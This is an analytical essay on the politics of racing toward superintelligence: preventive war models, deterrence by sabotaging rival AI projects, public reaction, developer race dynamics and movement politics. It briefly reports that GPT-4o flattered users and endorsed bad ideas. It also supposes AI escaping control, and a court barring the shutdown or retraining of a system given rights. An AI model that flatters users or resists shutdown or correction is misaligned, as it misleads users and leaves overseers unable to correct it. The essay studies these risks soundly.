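Suppose a government expects its chance of winning a war to fall from 0.5 to 0.05 once its rival has superintelligence, a drop of 0.45. If the war would cost each side 0.15, for a combined 0.3, attacking now is worth 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. The best peace the government could get later is worth 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20, so it gains by attacking. If the war would cost each side 0.3, for a combined 0.6, attacking is worth 0.20 and the best later peace is worth 0.35, so the government does better to wait.

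In Fearon's full model, the states bargain again in every period, so the rising state can offer concessions now to avoid the war. These may not be enough. Suppose the present period makes up a tenth of the total value at stake. Even if the rising state gives up everything it could claim in that period, its rival gets only 0.1, and little or nothing afterwards. If the chances of winning are the same as before, attacking is worth 0.5 minus the rival's losses from fighting, so the rival does better by attacking whenever those losses are below 0.4. To prevent this, the rising state would also have to hand over some of its future power, which it cannot do by making a promise.

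The same kind of inequality describes a preemptive attack, in which a state strikes because whoever goes first has the advantage. Powell (2006) argues that one basic mechanism underlies both kinds of war. Advanced AI could create both incentives at once if it seemed likely to give its owner a lasting lead and also made surprise attacks more effective.

A government acts on its belief about p2, which may be wrong. Suppose superintelligence would lower its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.4. That drop of 0.1 is too small to justify a war with a combined cost of 0.3, but a government that believed p2 was 0.05 would start the war anyway. Governments can also misjudge the cost. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) warn that a rival might bomb American data centers and chip factories because it believed the war would stay limited.

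Leaders get their ideas about p2 partly from experts. The Washington Times reported that in March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organization that often advises the military, told a Senate committee that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon". AGI means AI that outperforms people across most tasks. Such a warning can be reasonable and still make an attack look more attractive to a government that expects its rival to get the weapon first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma in whether to warn policymakers. In his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) writes that keeping them uninformed about powerful AI sounds crazy, but that whether states go to war over it probably depends on whether their leaders come to believe in it.

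### Whether AI would overturn nuclear deterrence

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon doubts that AI would make p2 fall so far between nuclear powers. North Korea's economy is tiny beside that of the United States, he notes, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. AGI might make a state much richer and give it far better drones, but that state would still put its own cities at risk by invading a nuclear-armed rival.

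To escape that danger, the state with AGI would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop all of them on their way. Fearon thinks neither is likely. An enormous number of things would have to go right in a first strike, and nobody could test it beforehand. Even with a perfect missile shield in place, a rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country as traffickers smuggle drugs. He concludes that the prospect of coming second doesn't warrant "present-day panic" or dangerous policies. He worries more that AGI will help terrorists make biological weapons and help small groups turn citizens against each other.

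Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less confident that anyone can know whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They compare people who ask this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon had anticipated the objection, writing that if AI may have any power that physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere at once, by force if necessary, and there is little left to discuss.

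Fearon's argument is strong for AI that is only somewhat better than people, because such a system still has to get weapons built and armies trained. It is weaker for a superintelligence, because nobody can list its methods in advance. Even if he is right, his argument prevents a war only if governments accept it. Karl Mueller of RAND, in his chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues, says that leaders' beliefs about how close AGI is and what it will do matter more for deterrence than the facts.

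### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists hope that the threat of attack can prevent a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a state racing toward superintelligence threatens its rivals, because it may dominate them if it keeps control of the AI and everyone may die if it doesn't. Rivals will therefore disable the project before it is finished, they argue, and since each government can foresee this, none should try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

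Sabotage could begin covertly. Spies learn what a rival is building, then hackers or bribed insiders degrade the training of its AI, much as the Stuxnet software sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment program. If that fails, a government can openly attack a data center's cooling or power supply, and then use missiles or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles will probably be unnecessary.

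They also want governments to make these threats predictable. Each government should explain in advance how it would respond to specific actions, build large data centers far from cities, and accept inspections so that others can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. They want states to agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. They also want to keep large stocks of AI chips away from rogue states and extremists, because the scheme works only among rational actors.

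The low cost of sabotage is a problem for the scheme because, in the inequality above, a lower cost of war means that a smaller loss of power justifies an attack. If an attack that stayed hidden cost the two sides only 0.02 between them, a 0.03 drop in power would be enough. Mueller similarly argues that there is little reason not to try a low-cost attack, even if it will probably fail. MAIM might therefore lead to many small attacks, any of which could escalate if the victim mistook it for the start of a war.

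Sabotage may also fail. Rendall and colleagues write that it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's program, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. Two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, conclude in an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles and become dangerously unstable.

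Even a successful strike might only delay the victim's AI program. Bombs can destroy chips and buildings, but the researchers and their methods would probably survive, and the victim would have a new reason to hurry. The simple inequality is based on the assumption that a war settles the dispute. If the attack delays the program by only two years, the attacker suffers the losses of a war and then faces the same choice again.

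*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favor resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disable and to prepare defenses against AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the AI race takes.

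Protecting data centers conflicts with MAIM. It gives an enemy less reason to attack, but it also makes a runaway project harder to stop. How much that matters depends on how likely AI is to escape control. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% has little reason to leave data centers exposed, while someone who puts it at 10% might want rivals to keep the ability to shut down each other's projects, even at some risk of war.

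### How likely a preventive war is

RAND has studied the question most closely. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework of the factors that push states toward preventive war over AGI. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the framework to three scenarios and finds the probability of war low in absolute terms.

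Clark quotes the four factors: what kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three correspond roughly to terms in the inequality. The fourth matters because a government that expects to fight sooner or later gains little by waiting. The danger is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will come fast, and that the first country's lead will last. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a country that is behind has time to catch up.

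The study also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This differs from the usual story, in which a state that is behind bombs the leader out of fear. A state that already has AGI can see what it stands to lose, and its new strength may make an attack look less risky. A state that is behind has to act on a forecast, against an opponent that is not yet overwhelmingly strong but may have nuclear weapons.

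China may not be frightened enough to attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders might let the United States reach AGI first, then steal the results and try to use them better. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. It also says that Chinese intelligence will probably follow American progress closely, so those doubts could fade if the evidence changed.

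Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. This makes them slow to prepare for a loss of control but also less likely to start a war. A campaign that persuaded governments to take superintelligence seriously could reduce the risk of a technical failure but raise the risk of an attack.

Their doubts don't apply in every case. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a government might do so again if it were clear that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A race could also make an existing quarrel more dangerous, such as the one over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's explanations to superintelligence and finds a significant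 risk of war before any state develops it, mainly because of the commitment problem.

The record so far fits the low estimate better. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, although nuclear weapons were a far more certain threat than superintelligence is now. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but it was already in conflict with the United States, so the data centers need not have been the reason for the fighting.

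### Would such a war be irrational?

A government that started a preventive war over AI could be acting rationally, and its leaders need not be hysterical or misinformed. On Fearon's account, the side that is growing weaker may do best to attack even when both sides agree about their relative strength, understand each other's aims perfectly and want to avoid the damage of fighting. The war is still a waste, because both sides would have preferred an enforceable settlement.

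Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914. German leaders were willing to risk a European war partly because they feared the growth of Russian power. A Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have been worth little once Russia was stronger. But Fearon doesn't think this fear alone caused the war, since the Germans seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. The historian A. J. P. Taylor had gone further, writing that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

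Error can still be a major cause of war. If governments judged their prospects rationally, an opponent's refusal to back down in a crisis should sometimes make them less sure of winning. Fearon wrote that he knew of no clear case of this happening. A government that had convinced itself that a rival's AI would leave it helpless might be just as slow to change its mind.

Better intelligence could correct a false estimate of p2, but a government that correctly expects a large loss of power would need some guarantee about how its rival will behave later. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, as European powers once did when they let rivals make compensating gains in territory. Mueller suggests that transparency or agreements to share technology could serve a similar purpose for AI. But if AI is likely to escape control,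 sharing the most advanced systems would give more states the chance to cause a catastrophe, even as it narrowed the gap in power.

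## The view that people will react too little or too late

Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to wait for concrete evidence of superintelligence, and policymakers who wait may act too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, doubts that any evidence will persuade people in time. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argues that people ignore signs of danger largely because they fear looking foolish, and that nothing short of AGI itself will remove that fear.

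### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky starts from a well-known social psychology experiment. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a small room. A few minutes later they let white smoke in through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror to see whether anyone would report it.

| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
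|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

The result for groups is worse than it looks, because a group counted as reporting the smoke if any of its three members did. If each member had behaved like a student sitting alone, at least one would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Eight groups are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

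Yudkowsky thinks nobody in the groups wanted to look panicky over something harmless. Each student tried to look calm while glancing at the others, who were doing the same, so everyone saw calm faces. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. He writes that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke, but everybody hears it and knows that the others do too, so nobody loses face by leaving.

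He gives several reasons why AI will never set off such an alarm. One is that inventors often fail to see a breakthrough coming, and people outside the leading project know even less. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

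Yudkowsky also doubts that experts who call AGI distant have a working theory of progress. At one conference, after a panel of well-known researchers had agreed that it was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two offered tentative answers. He also cites a survey of 352 researchers. Those asked when machines would be able to do every occupation gave a combined forecast of an even chance within 121 years, while those asked a nearly identical question about every task gave 44 years. The order of the questions may explain part of the gap, since the first group had already given dates for several specific occupations and may have felt obliged to put "all occupations" later.

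Some researchers have said they would be convinced that AGI was close if they could see how to build it with current tools, no longer found their work difficult, or met a program that seemed really intelligent in conversation. Yudkowsky objects that these signs would come too late to be useful. Tools improve every few years, but researchers at the frontier always work on whatever is still hard.

### Do people need an alarm?

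Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, who helped run that survey, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that real fire alarms often fail to make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, all in the restaurant. According to an evacuation expert she cites, customers who had paid for their meals thought they had time to finish them, although they could see the smoke and hear the alarms.

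She thinks people usually respond to danger by talking. For example, someone asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, someone else agrees, and a third person goes to look. Each step makes the next less embarrassing. Concern about the ozone layer and about early genetic engineering grew in roughly this way, without a single event that convinced everybody. Once a worried group is large enough, its members may even win each other's approval for being worried, so embarrassment stops holding them back.

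Grace also questions what the experiment shows. The smoke was harmless, so the groups that ignored it were right, and people in a group may reasonably learn from each other's reactions, which a person alone can't do. The students later said they had taken the smoke for steam, air-conditioning vapor or even a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Latané and Darley leaned toward the view that calm companions change how people interpret a sign of danger. Fear of looking scared doesn't explain well the result of an earlier experiment, in which people were slower to help someone having a seizure if they thought others could hear it too, even though nobody could see how they reacted.

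The difference affects how to get people to take AI more seriously. If people privately believe in the danger but are embarrassed to show it, a few respected figures who speak up could lead many others to voice their concern. If other people's calm has convinced them that there is little danger, they also need better evidence.

Grace's criticism does not refute Yudkowsky's claim that no event will convince everyone at once, and she agrees that people tend to act less on a risk when others are watching. But it does refute his view that society will do nothing until the end. He expected that saying AGI was 10 or 15 years away would become acceptable only when AGI was very close. Yet leaders of AI companies now discuss much shorter timelines, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction without waiting for an alarm. Yudkowsky could reply that AGI is now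 very close, as his prediction would imply.

The speed of public reaction is a harder problem for Grace. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and governments agreed on a treaty to limit them in 1987. If AI went from worrying to uncontrollable in two years, an agreement that took eleven years to reach would be useless. Grace herself suspects that agreement to act on AI will come too late.

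Some of her remedies would save time. A company could decide in advance which test results would make it stop a project, and give someone the authority to enforce the decision. People who write such a rule long before an emergency don't look frightened, and those who follow it later are only doing their jobs. She also suggests discussing risks in small groups, where people can more easily admit they are worried.

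### Why sensible developers may race

Developers who agree about the danger may still fail to act on it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an outcome in which every company spends less on safety than it would like and none gains much advantage over the others.

Suppose that two developers, A and B, each value building the first successful AI at 100, a rival's success at 20 and a disaster at 0. A careful project never causes a disaster but always loses to a hasty one. A hasty project causes a disaster 30% of the time. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to finish first. These invented figures give the following average payoffs:

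| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 60, B 60 | A 14, B 70 |
| **A is hasty** | A 70, B 14 | A 42, B 42 |

A does better by being hasty whatever B does, because 70 is more than 60 and 42 is more than 14. The same is true for B, so both are hasty and end up with 42 each and a 30% risk of disaster, although both would prefer 60 each and no risk.

Convincing A and B that the danger is greater may not be enough to make them careful. If haste caused a disaster more than 40% of the time, A would no longer gain by being hasty against a careful rival. But A would still gain by being hasty against a hasty one, because B's project would endanger A anyway. Both would be careful only if each could trust the other to be careful too. At the original 30% risk, a penalty of more than 28 for haste would make both careful, because each would then do better by being careful,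 whatever the other did.

Governments may reason the same way. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a more general model in which teams choose how careful to be. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

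Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and it now runs an extra risk of ε whenever it wins, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

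s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. More teams means less safety, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so has less to lose by taking risks. A higher μ makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The other formulas in the paper cover teams that know their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. For e = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is:

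| What each team knows | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because it tells teams when cutting safety will pay. Suppose everyone can see that the leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety s. The team in second place can catch up by choosing s − Δ, and this is worthwhile if

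s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which is the same as s > Δ/e. To discourage the challenge, the leader lowers its own safety to Δ/e. A leader far ahead can afford full precautions, but one that is only slightly ahead drops nearly all of them.

The pattern has exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, a race can be safer when every team's capability is public than when each team knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took large risks. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. With two teams and μ = 2, halving enmity (e) to 0.5 cuts the risk from 33% to 19% if each team knows only its own capability, and from 42% to 23% if everything is public.

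Taken literally, the model implies that secrecy is safer, but it leaves out the possibility of an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can destroy the trust an agreement needs. Information about a rival is harmful when teams can only compete, but it becomes valuable if they can use it to check that each is keeping a promise. The model also assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous its choices are. In reality, developers disagree about the risk, and the one that most underestimates it has the least reason to slow down.

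There is still little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a game of at least five rounds. An unsafe move took a player forward 1.5 steps and a safe move 1 step, but unsafe moves raised the risk that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

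The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. When the researchers looked at the data again, they found that players were more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and that players who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead.

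The researchers had not planned these later tests, and the effect of a player's position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The evidence is therefore weaker than the title suggests. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI disaster would hurt the careful developer too. The link between one player's unsafe move and the next player's was more consistent, which suggests that one developer's visible commitment to safety might influence others.

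### Waiting until governments cannot act

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to stop the AI race before they decide to stop it. Peter Barnett works at MIRI, which already wants a halt, but he argues that governments should preserve the option to halt even if they don't want to use it now. His plan would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power and move all large groups of AI chips into data centers that other countries could monitor.

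Barnett lists 15 developments that could undermine such a plan, and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse. One of these five is the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training it might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but it might then run on only a few. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copy was left.

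Better training methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Estimates of the reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At those rates, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 100 in about two to six years, and 100 chips could be hidden in one room.

Public opinion could also end the chance to restrain AI. Barnett expects the economy, the military and ordinary people to become dependent on AI, which would make the immediate losses from restraint more visible than the danger it prevents. Investors will have put large sums into data centers, expecting progress to continue. People may be grateful for new medicines or fond of AI companions, and companies can promise still greater benefits from the next system. He adds that job losses or criminal use of AI could instead increase public support for restraint.

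Dependence on AI doesn't necessarily make people oppose restraint. Heavy use doesn't imply approval either, as the fears recorded in the September 2026 Politico poll suggest. Barnett's plan would let people keep using existing systems, so someone who relies on a chatbot at work would lose only future improvements. Investors would lose much more. But if an existing system were already catastrophically dangerous, governments would have to restrict its use as well, and dependence would be a much greater obstacle.

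Barnett says there are no clear points of no return, so he advises governments to start tracking chips and building ways to monitor them before knowing whether these measures will be needed. This applies Yudkowsky's argument to policy. Barnett considers the downsides small, but someone who shares Bostrom's fear of a permanent ban, or Weiss-Blatt's fear of surveillance, would count the existence of such systems as a downside in itself.

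In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026) doubts that society would quietly accept gradual disempowerment, in which AI slowly replaces people in the economy, culture and government until they have no influence left. He objects that such scenarios include the ways society makes the problem worse but leave out the opposition that disempowerment would provoke. People organize against changes they dislike, and they act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. A rumor that a bank is failing can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it. Similarly, Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a major social upheaval before such AI exists.

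People have resisted technology many times, which counts against any forecast of steady, unopposed decline. But these cases don't show that resistance to AI would come in time or be aimed at the right thing. Protesters might stop a data center in one town while the most dangerous research continued in another country.

### Attachment to AI systems

Some people may be slow to react because they like the AI they use. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend or a partner. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, and withdrew it from ChatGPT only in February 2026, despite further protests. OpenAI said at the time that about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That share is small, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, most of whom could not select the old model without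 paying.

People can also become attached to the qualities that make a system unreliable. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas. If a company or government has to withdraw a dangerous system quickly, some of its users may fight to keep it. But the people who campaigned for GPT-4o wanted to keep an old model, so a ban on training new ones would have suited them.

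In August 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, then the head of Microsoft's AI division, warned about "seemingly conscious AI", a system that remembers its user, has a consistent personality, pursues goals and talks convincingly about its own feelings. He thought companies could build one within a few years, using technology that already existed or soon would, though he saw no evidence that current systems were conscious. He feared that many people would believe the illusion and campaign for AI systems to have rights, even citizenship. He argued that companies should build AI that is useful to people and avoid making it seem like a person.

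If Suleyman is right that such systems feel nothing, granting them rights could do serious harm. A court might forbid engineers to switch off or retrain a faulty system, and people might devote care and money to a program that could not benefit from either. But he could be wrong. In 2024 the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo and several colleagues argued that there was a realistic possibility that some AI systems would have interests of their own in the near future, either because they were conscious or because they were capable enough as agents. They did not claim that any existing system had such interests, but they urged companies to start assessing whether their systems did. If a future system could suffer, people who dismissed its apparent distress would be reacting too little.

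A chatbot's statements about its feelings can't establish whether it has any, because it has learned from enormous amounts of human writing about feelings, and its developers can train it to claim or deny them. Following Suleyman's advice to train chatbots not to mention having feelings would prevent some users from being misled, but it would also make a system that did have feelings harder to recognize.

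## The view that technologists misjudge ordinary people

Bostrom fears that people will follow the herd, de Garis expects them to fight a world war, and Yudkowsky expects them to look calm and do nothing when there are signs of danger. All three have spent much of their careers thinking about AI. Other writers suspect that people with this background misjudge everyone else and keep making plans for a public they don't understand.

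### Forecasts that left the public out

In May 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that forecasts of when AGI would arrive ignored moral stigma. Forecasters mostly considered how hard the technical problems were and assumed that the field would keep attracting money and talent. Miller thought an angry public could cut off both.

According to Miller, people have already learned to fear thinking machines from two centuries of stories, from *Frankenstein* to *Ex Machina*, and it would take only some real harm to turn that fear against AI companies. He expected this harm to be mass unemployment, sexual uses of AI or violent crimes committed with it. People would then see AI research as evil, and the stigma would spread to anyone associated with it. Researchers' friends and families would be ashamed of them, and many researchers would leave the field, since they are used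 to admiration and can easily earn a good living elsewhere. Some investors would shun AI companies, as some already shun tobacco and weapons, and others would sell as the share price fell. Landlords, lawyers and chip suppliers would stop doing business with these companies. Stigma would also make laws against AGI easier to pass and enforce, because people report neighbors and colleagues who do what everyone considers evil.

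Bostrom warned about roughly this process a few months later, calling it a permafrost, though Miller took no position in his essay on whether it would be good.

Hostility came sooner than Miller predicted. He thought job losses would probably set it off in five to twenty years, so not before 2028. He also expected fear of AI to drive talent away, but the companies have not run short of people or money. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who studies Silicon Valley culture, told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that about half of a friend's class of PhD students at Berkeley had decided to finish early and join AI companies. Some fear of AI is attracting talent, as many young workers Sun spoke to were afraid that anyone without a stake in a leading company would be poor once AI did most of the work.

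In *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, written around the end of 2024, Seth Herd, who works on preventing misalignment, argues that people's feelings about chatbots reveal little about how they will feel about a machine that keeps its own goals from one day to the next and acts on them. Chatbots at the time answered a question and then stopped, so a user could admire one without wondering what it was planning.

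Herd thinks this also explains why specialists were often calmer than laypeople. When specialists heard warnings about AI, they thought of the systems they worked on, while laypeople thought of the AI in films, which does have goals, so building something smarter than people struck them as plainly alarming, if remote. Once laypeople see that the prospect is no longer remote, Herd thinks their opinion could change within weeks, as it did at the start of the Covid pandemic, when a few frightened people warned their friends, who warned others.

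He isn't sure that such a change would help. An alarmed public might insist that the government take control of AGI projects, which he considers the least bad outcome. It might also slow American companies until the race with China was close, and developers might then cut corners on safety. Ideally, he writes, the warning would come from AI agents that are capable enough to lose their users' money but too error-prone to cause worse harm.

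Something like the sudden change he described happened in September 2026, when Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, according to Fortune (2026), and Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours. The argument had hardly changed, and more senior people had been making it since 2023. But the counts cover different periods, and someone who views a post has not necessarily changed their mind. By then people also had many reasons to dislike AI unrelated to machines having goals.

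### Useful and still unwanted

Sun thinks the industry misunderstands what people object to. In *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), she defines AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as an elite political project to be resisted. Its adherents believe that out-of-touch billionaires are forcing AI on the public to lay people off and surveil them. They may find ChatGPT useful and accept that driverless taxis are a little safer, but they don't think these benefits make up for changes they never agreed to.

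Her friends in the industry complain that banning data centers in one place only moves them to another country. She thinks they are probably right but have missed the point. Most people know nobody at an AI company and have no say in what it builds, so they use the few kinds of leverage they have, such as opposing a local data center.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sun contrasts this with the automation of factories in the twentieth century. Most of those workers had unions, and managers who wanted to bring in machines negotiated with union leaders, offering workers safer jobs and wages that would rise with productivity. Most office workers today have nobody to bargain for them, so Sun expects their anger to come out in less orderly ways.

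Her account gives two explanations of the hostility, which call for different remedies. One is that people feel powerless and want a say in decisions. But she also quotes the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who argues that people judge a technology by what it does to their incomes. Her own proposals are mostly about money, such as a visible public share of AI companies' wealth. If Frey is right, a large enough payment might calm people who still had no say in decisions. The factory agreements don't show which explanation is right, because the unions won both higher wages and a say in decisions.

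Sun also criticizes AI safety researchers. She writes that for years they worked almost entirely on existential risk and neglected everyday concerns such as jobs and mental health. When she told people in the field in early 2025 that she was interested in AI's effects on work, they dismissed her with "I don't worry much about short-term harms." She argues that instability also comes from the society in which an AI system operates, and that researchers will suffer for having ignored it. She doesn't say that the technical work was a mistake, and someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone has a respectable reason to put that danger first.

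### Whether to build a mass movement

Anton Leicht, a commentator whom Sun credits as one of the first to write seriously about these politics, worries that safety advocates will stir up public anger and then lose control of it. He made this case in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, shortly before Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025.

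Leicht argues that a mass movement needs a simple, stable demand, and that AI safety doesn't have one. If people had organized around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, their demands would have been unworkable by 2025. Supporters also can't see whether they are winning. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht therefore expects a safety movement to drift toward its members' other grievances, such as inequality or dislike of big companies, until people with those priorities take it over.

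Leicht also thinks organizers would spoil the support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted down a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he believes they did so because the public opposition looked genuine. If safety groups had organized it, the ban's supporters could have called it manufactured. He thinks protesters who went too far would hurt experts too. Research on other causes suggests that radicals can help moderates, but only while people can tell the two apart, and in AI safety they would probably share funders. He prefers small groups that speak for particular people on particular issues, like the youth organization Encode, which has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

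Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, presents the opposing case. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI and that whoever organizes voters will shape the result. Concern about existential risk isn't enough to mobilize those voters. It came last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll, and a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction, but he wants to bring people to the subject by what he calls side roads, starting from their worries about their children or a nearby data center. The article adds that organizing gives angry people an alternative to violence, and that decades of dire warnings about the climate have not led to the violence one might expect.

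Sherman's own career supports Leicht on one point. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language.

Events since then have weakened Leicht's advice more than his analysis. He was comparing a safety movement with the relative calm of 2025. By Sun's account, labor unions, environmentalists and social conservatives have since taken up AI for their own reasons, so safety advocates can no longer keep the issue out of mass politics by staying away. But Leicht's fear of capture looks justified. Sun notes that Senator Bernie Sanders now presents AI as a reason for single-payer health care and a tax on billionaires, both of which he had long supported.

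### Why insiders might get people wrong

Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, bluntly described the distance between AI researchers and everyone else in an interview with Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) recounts the interview. Lin said that nearly every human would become permanently unemployable and dependent on welfare, and he agreed that people should be angry at him and everyone else developing AI. But he did not expect to face that anger himself, because "we live in a bubble" and he would never meet the people who felt it.

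Lin predicted the public's anger and thought it was justified, so his viral interview doesn't prove that researchers misunderstand the public. Teslo suggests that his detachment may come from working in a small group of very similar people, rather than from indifference. That group seems to have protected him from the consequences of the anger he predicted. It may also explain why Miller's stigma has not driven researchers out of the laboratories, since strangers' contempt is easier to bear when friends and colleagues admire the work.

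Living in a bubble can also lead technologists to misjudge what other people think. People who expect AI to transform the world for the better are more likely to join an AI company. Many of them then live together, read the same books and go to the same parties, so they seldom meet anyone who disagrees. People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, which psychologists call the false consensus effect, and living this way probably makes it worse.

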